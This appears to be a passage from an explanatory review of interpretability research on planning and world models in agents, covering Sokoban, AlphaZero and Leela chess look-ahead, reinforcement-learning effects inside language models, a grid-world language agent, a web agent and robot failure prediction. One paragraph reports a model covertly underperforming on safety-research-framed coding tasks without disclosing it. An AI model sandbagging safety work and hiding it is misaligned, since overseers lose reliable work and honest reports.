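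The proof uses the agent's choices to work out the rules of its environment. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability. A researcher gives the agent a goal it can achieve in either of two ways: the door opens at most 30 times in 100 presses, or it opens more than 30 times. The agent has to commit to one of these with its first action, and a competent agent will choose the more likely one. The researcher then repeats this with other thresholds. If the agent's choice switches at around 65, the door must open about 65% of the time.

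In general, let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $\hat P$ the estimate from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P = 0.5$ and an agent achieves only half the best possible success rate ($\delta = 0.5$) on goals with up to 101 steps, the error is at most $\sqrt{0.5/50} = 0.1$. Lowering this bound to 0.01 would take goals with about 10,000 steps. So even a fairly unreliable agent must have learned a lot about its environment if it can handle long enough tasks.

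The result doesn't hold for agents whose goals depend only on the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect. The agent only has to pick the best action, and the same action can be best whether it works 20% or 90% of the time.

They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All of these agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

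The theorem shows that an agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct the rules of its environment. As Richens and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every state and goal would also satisfy the theorem, although it would never predict anything. The theorem doesn't cover the Sokoban agent, which has only one goal and acts in an environment where many pushes are irreversible. The evidence that this agent has part of a world model comes from its weights.

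### Could AI agents have found this?

In October 2026, AI agents tried to rediscover the results of Bush and colleagues. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) used a research environment called Station, where six agents based on Gemini, GPT and Claude models choose their own research directions, run experiments and write papers for one another. The agents received the game, a trained network and the question of whether model-free agents form internal plans, but had no access to the internet or the original paper. Du and Chung had divided that paper's results into 11 findings beforehand.

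On average over three runs, the agents recovered 8.33 of the 11 findings, or 75.8%. They recovered nearly all the findings about probing, but only 60% to 64% of those about how plans develop and what happens when someone edits them. They missed that the network searches from the boxes and the targets at once. Two other automated research systems, with at least as much time for experiments, recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%. Early on, those systems had often chosen unsuitable things to probe for, which limited all their later work.

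Two additions to Station improved recovery. A supervising agent made each of the other agents keep to its chosen direction for at least 60 rounds, and every 50 rounds each agent had to review its own work as an outside expert would. Without them, recovery fell to 57.9%, mainly because the agents kept probing instead of using what they had found to change the network's behaviour.

The agents may have learned about the original paper in training, since it appeared in April 2025 and some of the models have later knowledge cutoffs. Du and Chung reply that the models gave few of the findings when simply asked for them, and that a finding counted only with experimental evidence. Some entries on the list of findings describe methods as much as discoveries, such as using a probe that looks at one small area of the board, so the score partly measures whether the agents worked in the same way as the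 original team. Chung co-wrote both papers, but it is reassuring that one of the original paper's authors, who didn't know which system had written which report, agreed with the automatic scoring on 64 of 66 judgements.

The agents' other ideas were less impressive. In the same kind of expert review, 75% of their 24 proposals outside the original findings scored 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly for focusing on minor details.

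### Agents without a board in their memory

All the detailed evidence comes from a network whose memory has the same layout as the game. This helps the network, because moving a box one square is the kind of operation a small convolutional kernel performs. It also helps researchers, who can lay a channel over the board and see a path. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a different convolutional network that plays Sokoban, and preliminary evidence from a DRC agent in a simple version of Pac-Man, but these cases have grids too. It remains open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that a transformer, or a recurrent network whose memory is a single list of numbers, might learn a different algorithm.

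To find a plan in such an agent, researchers will first have to guess how the agent represents it. That was fairly easy in Sokoban, but a wrong guess would still have misled them. If Bush and colleagues had only probed for the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, they could have concluded that it had no significant plan. For an agent that writes software or controls a robot arm, there is no obvious equivalent of a Sokoban square marked with a direction, so a failed search for a plan could just mean that researchers looked for the wrong thing.

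## What happens inside a chess network that looks ahead?

Chess, like Sokoban, has a board that researchers can compare with a network's activations. It also has centuries of theory, so they can check whether a network represents the concepts human players use. Their first major subject was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with *Monte Carlo tree search*. Given a position, the network returns a probability for every move (its policy) and an estimate of how the game will end (its value). The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations before AlphaZero moves. Engineers designed the search to look ahead, but it is harder to find out whether the network also looks ahead by itself.

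### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes to predict chess concepts from the network's activations. One concept was whether the player still had both bishops. Others came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for properties such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The team trained a probe for each concept on each of the network's 20 blocks, at many points during a million-step training run. The probes always used the same positions from human games, so a rise in a probe's score had to come from a change in the network.

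Many concepts were hard to read from AlphaZero's activations before about 32,000 training steps, then quickly became easier. By 64,000 steps, a probe halfway through the network explained over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position, even though AlphaZero had not learned from Stockfish's formulas or human games.

McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's value estimate from the concepts, to find out which ones mattered for its judgement. Material, the total worth of each side's pieces, became a useful predictor at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility became useful from 32,000 steps. Standard opening moves appeared between 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

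Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, reached similar conclusions from games between successive versions, before seeing the other results. He thought the 16,000-step version lost to the 32,000-step version because it evaluated material poorly, and that the 64,000-step version's main advantage was that it evaluated king safety better.

AlphaZero's openings developed differently from human ones, though. In most of the oldest recorded games, White begins by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players tried a wider range of first moves only later. AlphaZero started with all 20 possible first moves about equally likely and gradually discarded most of them.

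The probes also gave an early sign of look-ahead, since they could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such captures because its search deals with them, so AlphaZero's network had apparently taken the next move into account.

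The team didn't edit the activations, so these results don't show whether the network uses what the probes read. The method also needs someone to write a formula for each concept, so it can't find ideas that are new to people.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new ideas by using AlphaZero's search in place of human labels. For each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and some weaker ones. If AlphaZero prefers a line because of some concept, then a direction $v$ in the network's activations should score higher along that line. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations $t$ moves into the preferred line and $z_t^-$ those at the same point of a weaker line. The method solves

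$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t,$$

where $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries. (Some margin is necessary in practice, because $v = 0$ satisfies the condition as written.) Suppose the activations are (2, 5) on the preferred line and (1, 5) on the weaker one. The second entry doesn't distinguish the lines, so the method gives it a weight of zero and returns a multiple of (1, 0). For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is the other way round.

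Schut and colleagues used only positions where AlphaZero disagreed with a slightly weaker version of itself. They then tested whether each concept was teachable by training a much weaker version of the network to copy AlphaZero's moves in positions that exemplified it. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They removed 27.1% of the rest by keeping only vectors that they could rebuild better from activations on AlphaZero's games than from those on human games.

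The surviving concepts have no names, so the team taught them through puzzles. In one example, most players would continue an attack on the enemy king, but AlphaZero moves its queen away to regroup on the other side of the board. Four grandmasters first solved puzzles from three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles from the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Each grandmaster saw 12 or 16 puzzles per phase, so the published percentages correspond to these counts:

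| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though the fourth by only one puzzle. The puzzles before and after were different and may not have been equally hard. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may have learned its general style of play instead of particular concepts. The experiment with the weaker network did include such a comparison, and training on a concept's own positions helped more than training on random ones.

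The teaching seems to have failed for at least one concept, which involved giving up material for space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before the lesson, but missed it in another afterwards. In the published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the team changed its claim that the results "show" an improvement to say that they "suggest" one, which is about as strong a claim as 52 answers can support.

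### A transformer with 64 tokens

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. Some versions of its network are transformers, and Jenner and colleagues studied one with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own residual stream, and attention heads carry information between squares in any direction.

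This makes Leela convenient for methods from language-model research. A researcher can patch one square at one layer, or look at the attention weights to see which squares exchange information. The output layer scores a move using only the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, so Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would store information about *future* moves on those moves' squares as well.

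They used the network without its search. A similar network playing this way has reached a rating of over 2600 on the website Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

### Choosing the puzzles and the corrupted boards

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning first move and a known best continuation. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third.

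Many puzzles don't require look-ahead, because a player can guess the answer from familiar patterns. To remove these, the researchers dropped any puzzle where a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave one of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. Of the rest, they kept only puzzles where Leela gave each of the player's correct moves at least 50%, which left about 22,500.

The researchers also used the weak network to choose the corrupted boards for activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a few hundred variants by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. They kept variants in which Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10% while the weak network's log-odds for it fell by no more than 0.2. They then chose the remaining variant that changed the weak network's policy least.

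Simple pattern recognition should therefore work almost the same way on both boards, so patching between them should have little effect on it. Patching is more likely to disrupt whatever lets Leela solve puzzles that the weak network can't.

### Three signs of look-ahead

The 1.88 drop in log-odds mentioned earlier came from patching the third move's landing square in layer 10. For comparison, the researchers patched the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the square they had corrupted. This lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to about 37%, compared with about 13% for the 1.88 drop.

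In early layers the corrupted square matters most, in middle layers the third move's landing square becomes important, and in late layers the first move's landing square matters most. One attention head in layer 12, L12H12, accounts for part of this shift. It often attends from the first move's landing square to the third move's, so it carries information from the later move to the earlier one. The head has $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ attention weights. Setting only the weight between those two landing squares to zero lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero.

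Other heads seem to work out what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move puts a rook on h4, a rook head could carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack. They blocked information leaving the third move's landing square only in heads that matched the piece. In 60% of the puzzles with a continuation longer than three moves, this lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5. Blocking it in heads for other pieces had little effect.

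Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's landing square, $t_3$, given the first move's, $t_1$. It imitates the way an attention head compares two squares:

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\big(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1}\big),$$

where $h_y$ is the activation on square $y$, and $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices. (The formula leaves out a constant.) The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

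The three results support one another, but they apply to selected positions. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, because otherwise they wouldn't have known which future moves to look for. This excludes cases where Leela looks ahead and still gets the answer wrong. The filters also exclude ordinary positions, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in a game.

The filters also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved there. The effects were generally weaker in the remaining puzzles, where L12H12's single weight mattered less than its other 4,095 weights combined.

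### Further ahead and along two lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth move's landing square usually affected the choice of first move, though how much depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The seventh move seems close to the limit of how far the network looks ahead. Patching its landing square had a small effect, and a probe found the square only slightly more accurately than in a network with random weights.

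Cruz grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found that the network relied on different heads for different groups. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and its effect is larger when the line ends in checkmate. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, is more active when there is no checkmate. In three-move puzzles where all the landing squares differ, no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 responds to similar patterns of squares whether they occur in moves one to three or in moves three to five, which suggests that the network can reuse the same mechanism at different depths.

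Probes can find the squares where the opponent's replies land, yet patching those squares has no clear direct effect. Jenner and colleagues had seen the same for the second move and suggested that the reply might be too obvious in these puzzles to matter.

Cruz also tested whether Leela considers more than one line. This required positions with two promising first moves, each leading to a predictable continuation on different squares, and only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles qualified. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move, as one would expect if a line becomes less attractive when its later moves stop working. The groups of puzzles were small, at 36 to 111 each, and Cruz leaves open whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

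### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the cases that Jenner and colleagues had left out. They used a version of the logit lens to find the move Leela would choose after each layer. Because Leela normalises the residual stream itself in every layer, they kept the normalisation in the remaining layers and switched off what those layers add, instead of skipping them entirely.

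To check that these intermediate policies made sense, they had them play one another:

| Policy read from | Input | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 351 | 993 | 1,082 | 1,356 | 1,670 | 2,268 |

Later layers play better overall, but an intermediate layer sometimes solves a puzzle that the full network gets wrong. Sandmann and colleagues call these puzzles *forgotten*. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. In every forgotten puzzle, Leela gives the player's later winning moves a probability above 50% once the right first move has been played.

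Most of these puzzles (87.3%) involve a sacrifice, and 45.6% end in checkmate. Leela usually plays a quiet move instead. But in 97.0% of the puzzles, its own value output rates the position after the right move above the position after the move Leela chose.

The same three tests gave similar results on these unsolved puzzles, which suggests that the network still looks ahead in them. The third move's landing square was again unusually important. Cutting the single weight in L12H12 lowered the right move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, and a probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 63.4% of cases, the right move still ranked first after the last attention block, so the final feed-forward block must have displaced it.

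This doesn't prove that the network found every forgotten answer by looking ahead. Sandmann and colleagues took puzzles where patching indicated look-ahead and the right move ranked first in the next-to-last layer. When they cut the weight in L12H12, the right move lost first place in only 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, other heads may have carried the same information, or the network may have found some answers by simpler means.

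### A late preference for safety

To see what changes in the late layers, Sandmann and colleagues measured which kinds of move each layer favours. They used Stockfish 8's formulas, as McGrath and colleagues had, but applied them to moves instead of activations. If $\Delta c_m$ is the change that move $m$ makes to a concept such as king safety, and $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives the move, then the layer's preference is

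$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m.$$

Suppose an attacking move lowers the safety of the player's own king by 20 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives these moves probabilities of 70% and 30% has a king-safety preference of −11, while a later layer that gives them 20% and 80% has a preference of +4. Leela shows a similar shift, with early and middle layers favouring threats against the opponent and late layers increasingly favouring moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

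The researchers then steered Leela against this preference. They calculated the direction in the activations that would most change it, averaged that direction over positions from ordinary games, and tried it at different layers and strengths. The best setting, at layer 13, reduced the weight Leela gave to the opponent's threats and recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Random directions did far worse in the same kind of test.

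That figure counts only gains from steering, because Leela had failed every puzzle in this set. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela with the same setting solved 519 that it had failed without steering, but failed 129 that it had solved. When the steering strength was chosen on one half of the puzzles and tested on the other, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so in those cases it can't have been restoring an answer that a late layer had dropped. Winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices or attacks, so a push towards aggression would produce some right answers anyway. The experiment is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the forgetting, but it doesn't show how the last layer overrides the solution. Sandmann and colleagues say they have no precise account of this.

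The researchers ruled out the possibility that Leela's preference for quiet moves comes from the search results its policy learns to imitate. When they ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the right move, so training would have taught the policy that move if these positions had come up. More probably, safe moves are usually best in ordinary games and the network favours them too broadly. The last layer is still useful on the puzzles Leela solves, where it helps the full engine find the move with less search.

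### What the mechanism predicts and what is missing

Leela doesn't find every forced checkmate two turns away, even though it can look ahead. The forgotten puzzles include about 2,000 of these checkmates. Jenner and colleagues' experiments show that look-ahead is important for the answer in many puzzles that Leela solves, but look-ahead doesn't guarantee that the answer will reach the output. To predict the move, a researcher also has to know what else affects it and how strongly.

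Steering results on the general set imply that only about 450 of its 10,000 puzzles were forgotten, while Leela solved more than 8,800, so it would be just as wrong to conclude that look-ahead rarely matters. A wrong answer doesn't show that a network lacks the ability to find the right one, and researchers who examine only successes can't tell how often that ability goes unused.

The largest gap is in explaining how Leela evaluates moves. In the Sokoban agent, researchers could watch negative values travel back from a wall and erase a bad route, but nobody has found an equivalent in Leela. Researchers know where Leela stores some future moves and which heads carry information about them. They don't know how it determines that a rook on h4 gives checkmate and not just check, or how it compares one line with another. One difficulty is that Leela calculates its attention weights partly with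 an extra network that takes the whole board as input, which makes it hard to explain why a head attends to a particular square.

Smaller networks may be easier to start with. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes Litman's study of Maia-3, a chess network with 5 million parameters, in which one attention head suppresses aimless knight moves. That involves evaluating a single move. Explaining how a network evaluates a whole line of moves would help settle whether Leela compares possible futures or recognises patterns that happen to span several moves.

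## Do these methods work on language-model and robot agents?

Language models used to learn only by imitation, predicting the next token of texts that people had written, while game-playing agents learned from rewards.

Developers now train language models by both imitation and reinforcement learning. After the imitation stage, a model writes whole answers, a grader scores them, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers also connect models to browsers, code editors and other tools, where a model acts, receives the result and acts again, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Researchers can therefore ask whether a language model has a map, a goal or a plan, as they did with the Sokoban and maze agents, but a language model has no channels that they can lay over a board.

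### What reinforcement learning changes inside a model

A model's SAE features are hard to compare before and after training, because two separately trained SAEs number their features differently and share only some of them. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training one SAE on activations from every stage of training. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model that its developers had already trained by imitation and reinforcement learning, and gave it more reinforcement learning on maths problems.

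Only about ten features changed much, and the largest changes were in the late layers. The features that became more active were mostly for arithmetic symbols, the markers around formulas, and breaks between paragraphs or steps. Some features for the objects and units in a problem became less active. Du and colleagues then added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model's activations, without any further training:

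| | Original model (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | Original model, steered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the required format | 5.0 | 17.5 | 19.2 |
| Any answer in the required format | 9.2 | 53.3 | 60.0 |

Steering reproduced the whole gain in this comparison, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as around 80%. When the graders checked only the answer and not its format, training and steering both made much less difference. So most of the early improvement came from putting answers in a format the grader could recognise.

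Training for 2,000 more steps had a larger effect, raising the share of right answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%. In a related model, Du and colleagues found 29 school maths problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they let the original model try each problem 64 times, it solved all 29 at least once. This suggests that, at least on easy problems, training mainly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. On such problems, though, some of the 64 attempts may have reached the right number by faulty reasoning.

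Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared the two kinds of training directly. They took two base models, which had learned only to predict text, and trained one copy of each by imitation and another by reinforcement learning on the same data. To compare the copies they used a *crosscoder*, an SAE with one list of features for several models but a separate decoder for each. If $w_{\text{base}}$ and $w_{\text{new}}$ are a feature's decoder vectors in the base model and the trained copy, then

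$$\frac{\lVert w_{\text{new}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert w_{\text{new}}\rVert}$$

measures how specific the feature is to the copy. With sizes of 1 and 3, the score is 0.75. A score of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally.

Most features scored close to 0.5 after either kind of training. But imitation quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training. Imitation also changed the copies' behaviour more. On a test of common sense, one base model scored 77.6%, its imitation-trained copy 30.1% and its reinforcement-trained copy 76.1%.

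Shi and colleagues also found a small set of features that were more active after reinforcement learning on problems from many subjects. Disabling them made the trained model worse at tasks outside its training, and amplifying them made the base model better. They interpret these features as controlling generalisation. However, a feature that helps on every subject might just make answers easier to grade, and Du and colleagues' results show that this effect can be large.

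Reinforcement learning can also strengthen unwanted behaviour. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. The model did not disclose its weaker work on the safety tasks. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

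### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a language model in a setting much like the mouse's maze. OpenAI trained this model, GPT-OSS-20B, by imitation and then reinforcement learning, and it writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model received the whole grid as text, with one token per square, and had to reach a goal square one move at a time.

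On 7 × 7 grids, 97.3% of the agent's moves were on a shortest path, compared with 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. The number of walls had an even larger effect, with the share falling from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in dense mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on a habit like the CoinRun agent's tendency to go right.

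The agent did tend to pick up keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected that key 67.3% of the time, compared with about half for an agent with no preference. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of games described in its training data.

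To look for a map, the researchers recorded activations at the last three tokens before the model began its reasoning. They trained a probe to predict what was on a square from these activations $h$ and the square's coordinates. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons was right about 70% of the time, and at best 75.7%, on 11 × 11 grids. A linear probe was right 39.1% of the time on those grids. The better probe tended to label several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its top prediction was on average less than two steps from the real goal, even on the largest grids.

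Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model stores a rough map in a non-linear form. The comparison doesn't really show this, because their linear probe could hardly have succeeded. For each kind of square $c$, it computes a score

$$w_c^\top h + u_c x + v_c y + b_c.$$

A different grid changes $h$, which raises or lowers the score for "goal" by the same amount on every square, so the same square always scores highest, wherever the goal is. A fairer test would use linear probes to predict the goal's row and column from $h$ alone. There is a precedent for changing the probe. Researchers first used a non-linear probe to read the board from a language model trained on Othello moves, and Nanda and others later showed that a linear probe could do it.

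The non-linear probe's success is also weaker evidence than a linear probe's would be, because a probe with 1,000 hidden neurons can learn a lot by itself, as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks showed. The results support the claim that the activations contain the rough positions of the agent and the goal, but not the claim that later layers have a map in a form they can use.

Next, the researchers tested whether the agent's moves made sense on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. They take this as a sign that the agent was pursuing its goal with a blurred picture of the grid. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because there are only four possible moves and two of them are often equally good. If the decoded map matched the agent's own picture, its moves should also fit that map better than the real grid,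 but they fit it slightly worse, at 82.5% against about 87%. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal improved the fit, but it also makes any move more likely to count as right.

### What changes after the model has reasoned

Arghal and colleagues repeated the probing at the end of the model's written reasoning. Accuracy in decoding the map fell from about 75% to 60%, but the next move became easier to decode. They trained a small transformer to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once, and it got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing.

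Activations from *before* the reasoning gave better predictions for sequences of five or more moves. The probe got five moves in a row right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because a probe that used only the rough direction of the goal and agents' tendency to repeat moves would easily beat it.

The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts what the model's activations represent from the layout of the grid towards the next action. That is plausible, but the model can also attend to its earlier reasoning text, so a plan that is no longer in the activations at the last few tokens may still be written out a hundred tokens earlier.

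Activation patching gave no evidence that the model uses the information the probes read. Patching a single layer at the tokens where the probes worked didn't change the agent's moves. Patching had an effect only when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the grid tokens or at the token just before the action.

### Plans that a probe can read and a model doesn't use

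Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that decoding a model's future words is never enough to show planning. A probe could predict the future output of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but counting takes no plan. They require two causal conditions. The model's internal representation of a word must cause it to write that word later (*forward planning*), and the same representation must cause it to write something beforehand that prepares for the word (*backward planning*).

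The researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Qwen's developers had trained these mainly to imitate larger Qwen models, which had gone through reinforcement learning. In the simplest task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so to choose "an" over "a", the model must already represent the next word. All five models did well when the right article was "a", but only the largest was reliable when it was "an". The two smallest always wrote "a".

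Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find features for "accountant" that were active before the article and fed into features for writing "an". Setting the planned word's features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five on examples the models had got wrong made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Amplifying random features didn't help. The effect mostly disappeared when they kept all the other features fixed, so the planned word influences the article through intermediate steps.

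The smaller models often produced the right answer but didn't choose the earlier words to fit it. When prompted to complete a sentence about dogs leaving, they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Rhyming gave a more negative result. The largest model rhymed its couplets about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced the features for the first line's rhyme with those for another sound, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't make it more likely than the original words did. These models seem to write most of the line before looking back for the rhyme, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose its rhymes early.

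A probe can predict a model's choice from activations that have little effect on that choice. The clearest example is a task in which each model read the first sentence of a children's story and had to add a sentence introducing a new animal. From the last token of the prompt, a probe could predict which of four common animals the model would choose, with F1 scores near 0.6 for two of the Qwen models and between 0.6 and 0.7 for a Llama model. An earlier study had treated results like these as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the last token's activations in every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model, the output changed to the other animal less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal didn't change at all.

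The probe may have been picking up clues in the story that make some animals more likely. The models could also have stored a plan at several tokens, in which case replacing one of them wouldn't be enough. But the sentences showed little sign of preparation either. One model introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that would fit many other animals.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may push models to plan more. In ordinary text prediction, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still continues from the correct "an" in the text. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own mistake. Their experiments didn't test this idea, but comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would test it directly.

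### A web agent that clicks on missing buttons

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that used live websites. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained by imitation and reinforcement learning. At each step it received a list of the actions available on the page, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions weren't on the list. For example, when asked to find a used Tesla, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist instead of clicking the available "Shop" link.

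A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these mistakes with an AUROC of 0.80, before the agent had written anything. Steering along a probe's direction at the point where the agent names its target corrected 85% of the mistakes and turned 7% of the valid actions into mistakes. If those rates held for all the agent's actions, the share of invalid actions would fall from about 33% to about 10%. A corrected action is one that exists on the page, but it may still be the wrong thing to do.

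This repair isn't impressive, since a program could catch every such mistake by comparing the action with the list. The study's purpose was to explain the mistakes, and on that the results were mixed. The probe showed that the agent was often heading for a mistake before it began to write. Patching showed that the list of actions influenced the choice much more than the task description did. But Aghzal and colleagues couldn't find out why some lists led the agent to invent a button.

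They also couldn't find a circuit. The best combination of attention heads and feed-forward blocks corrected only 8.9% of the mistakes. Amplifying single feed-forward blocks did produce invalid actions, but these could be nonsense strings, unlike the plausible search boxes the agent normally invented. An SAE trained on ordinary text produced no useful features. Even the successful direction depended on the prompt's format. When the researchers changed the list of actions from one common layout to another, the probe became much worse and steering lost much of its effect.

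### Robots that learned by imitation

Many recent robots run on *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded movements by expert operators. OpenVLA and π0.5, the two most studied examples, learned to act this way, without reinforcement learning.

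In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found that these models keep much of their earlier knowledge of language after being trained on robot movements. They chose neurons whose outputs promote words such as "fast" or "slow" and set those neurons' activations to a fixed value while OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. The arm moved about 28% farther on average when they set the "fast" neurons than when they set the "slow" ones.

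Later work has tried to predict failures. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) recorded 500 attempts by OpenVLA at ten simulated household tasks, and 51.6% of the attempts succeeded. A classifier trained on SAE features to predict whether an attempt would fail had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for one that used the raw activations.

An alarm is only useful if someone can still prevent the failure. Rogers and colleagues therefore restarted the simulator from saved moments in each attempt and let the policy continue several times. They defined the *point of no return* as the moment after which its estimated chance of success stays at or below 10%. For predictions made before this point, the AUROC was 0.71 for SAE features and 0.65 for raw activations, with overlapping error bars. The number of useful alarms depends on the threshold:

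| Alarm threshold | Successful attempts with a false alarm (%) | Failures caught before the point of no return (%) | Median warning (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 88 | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 55 | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 33 | 70 |

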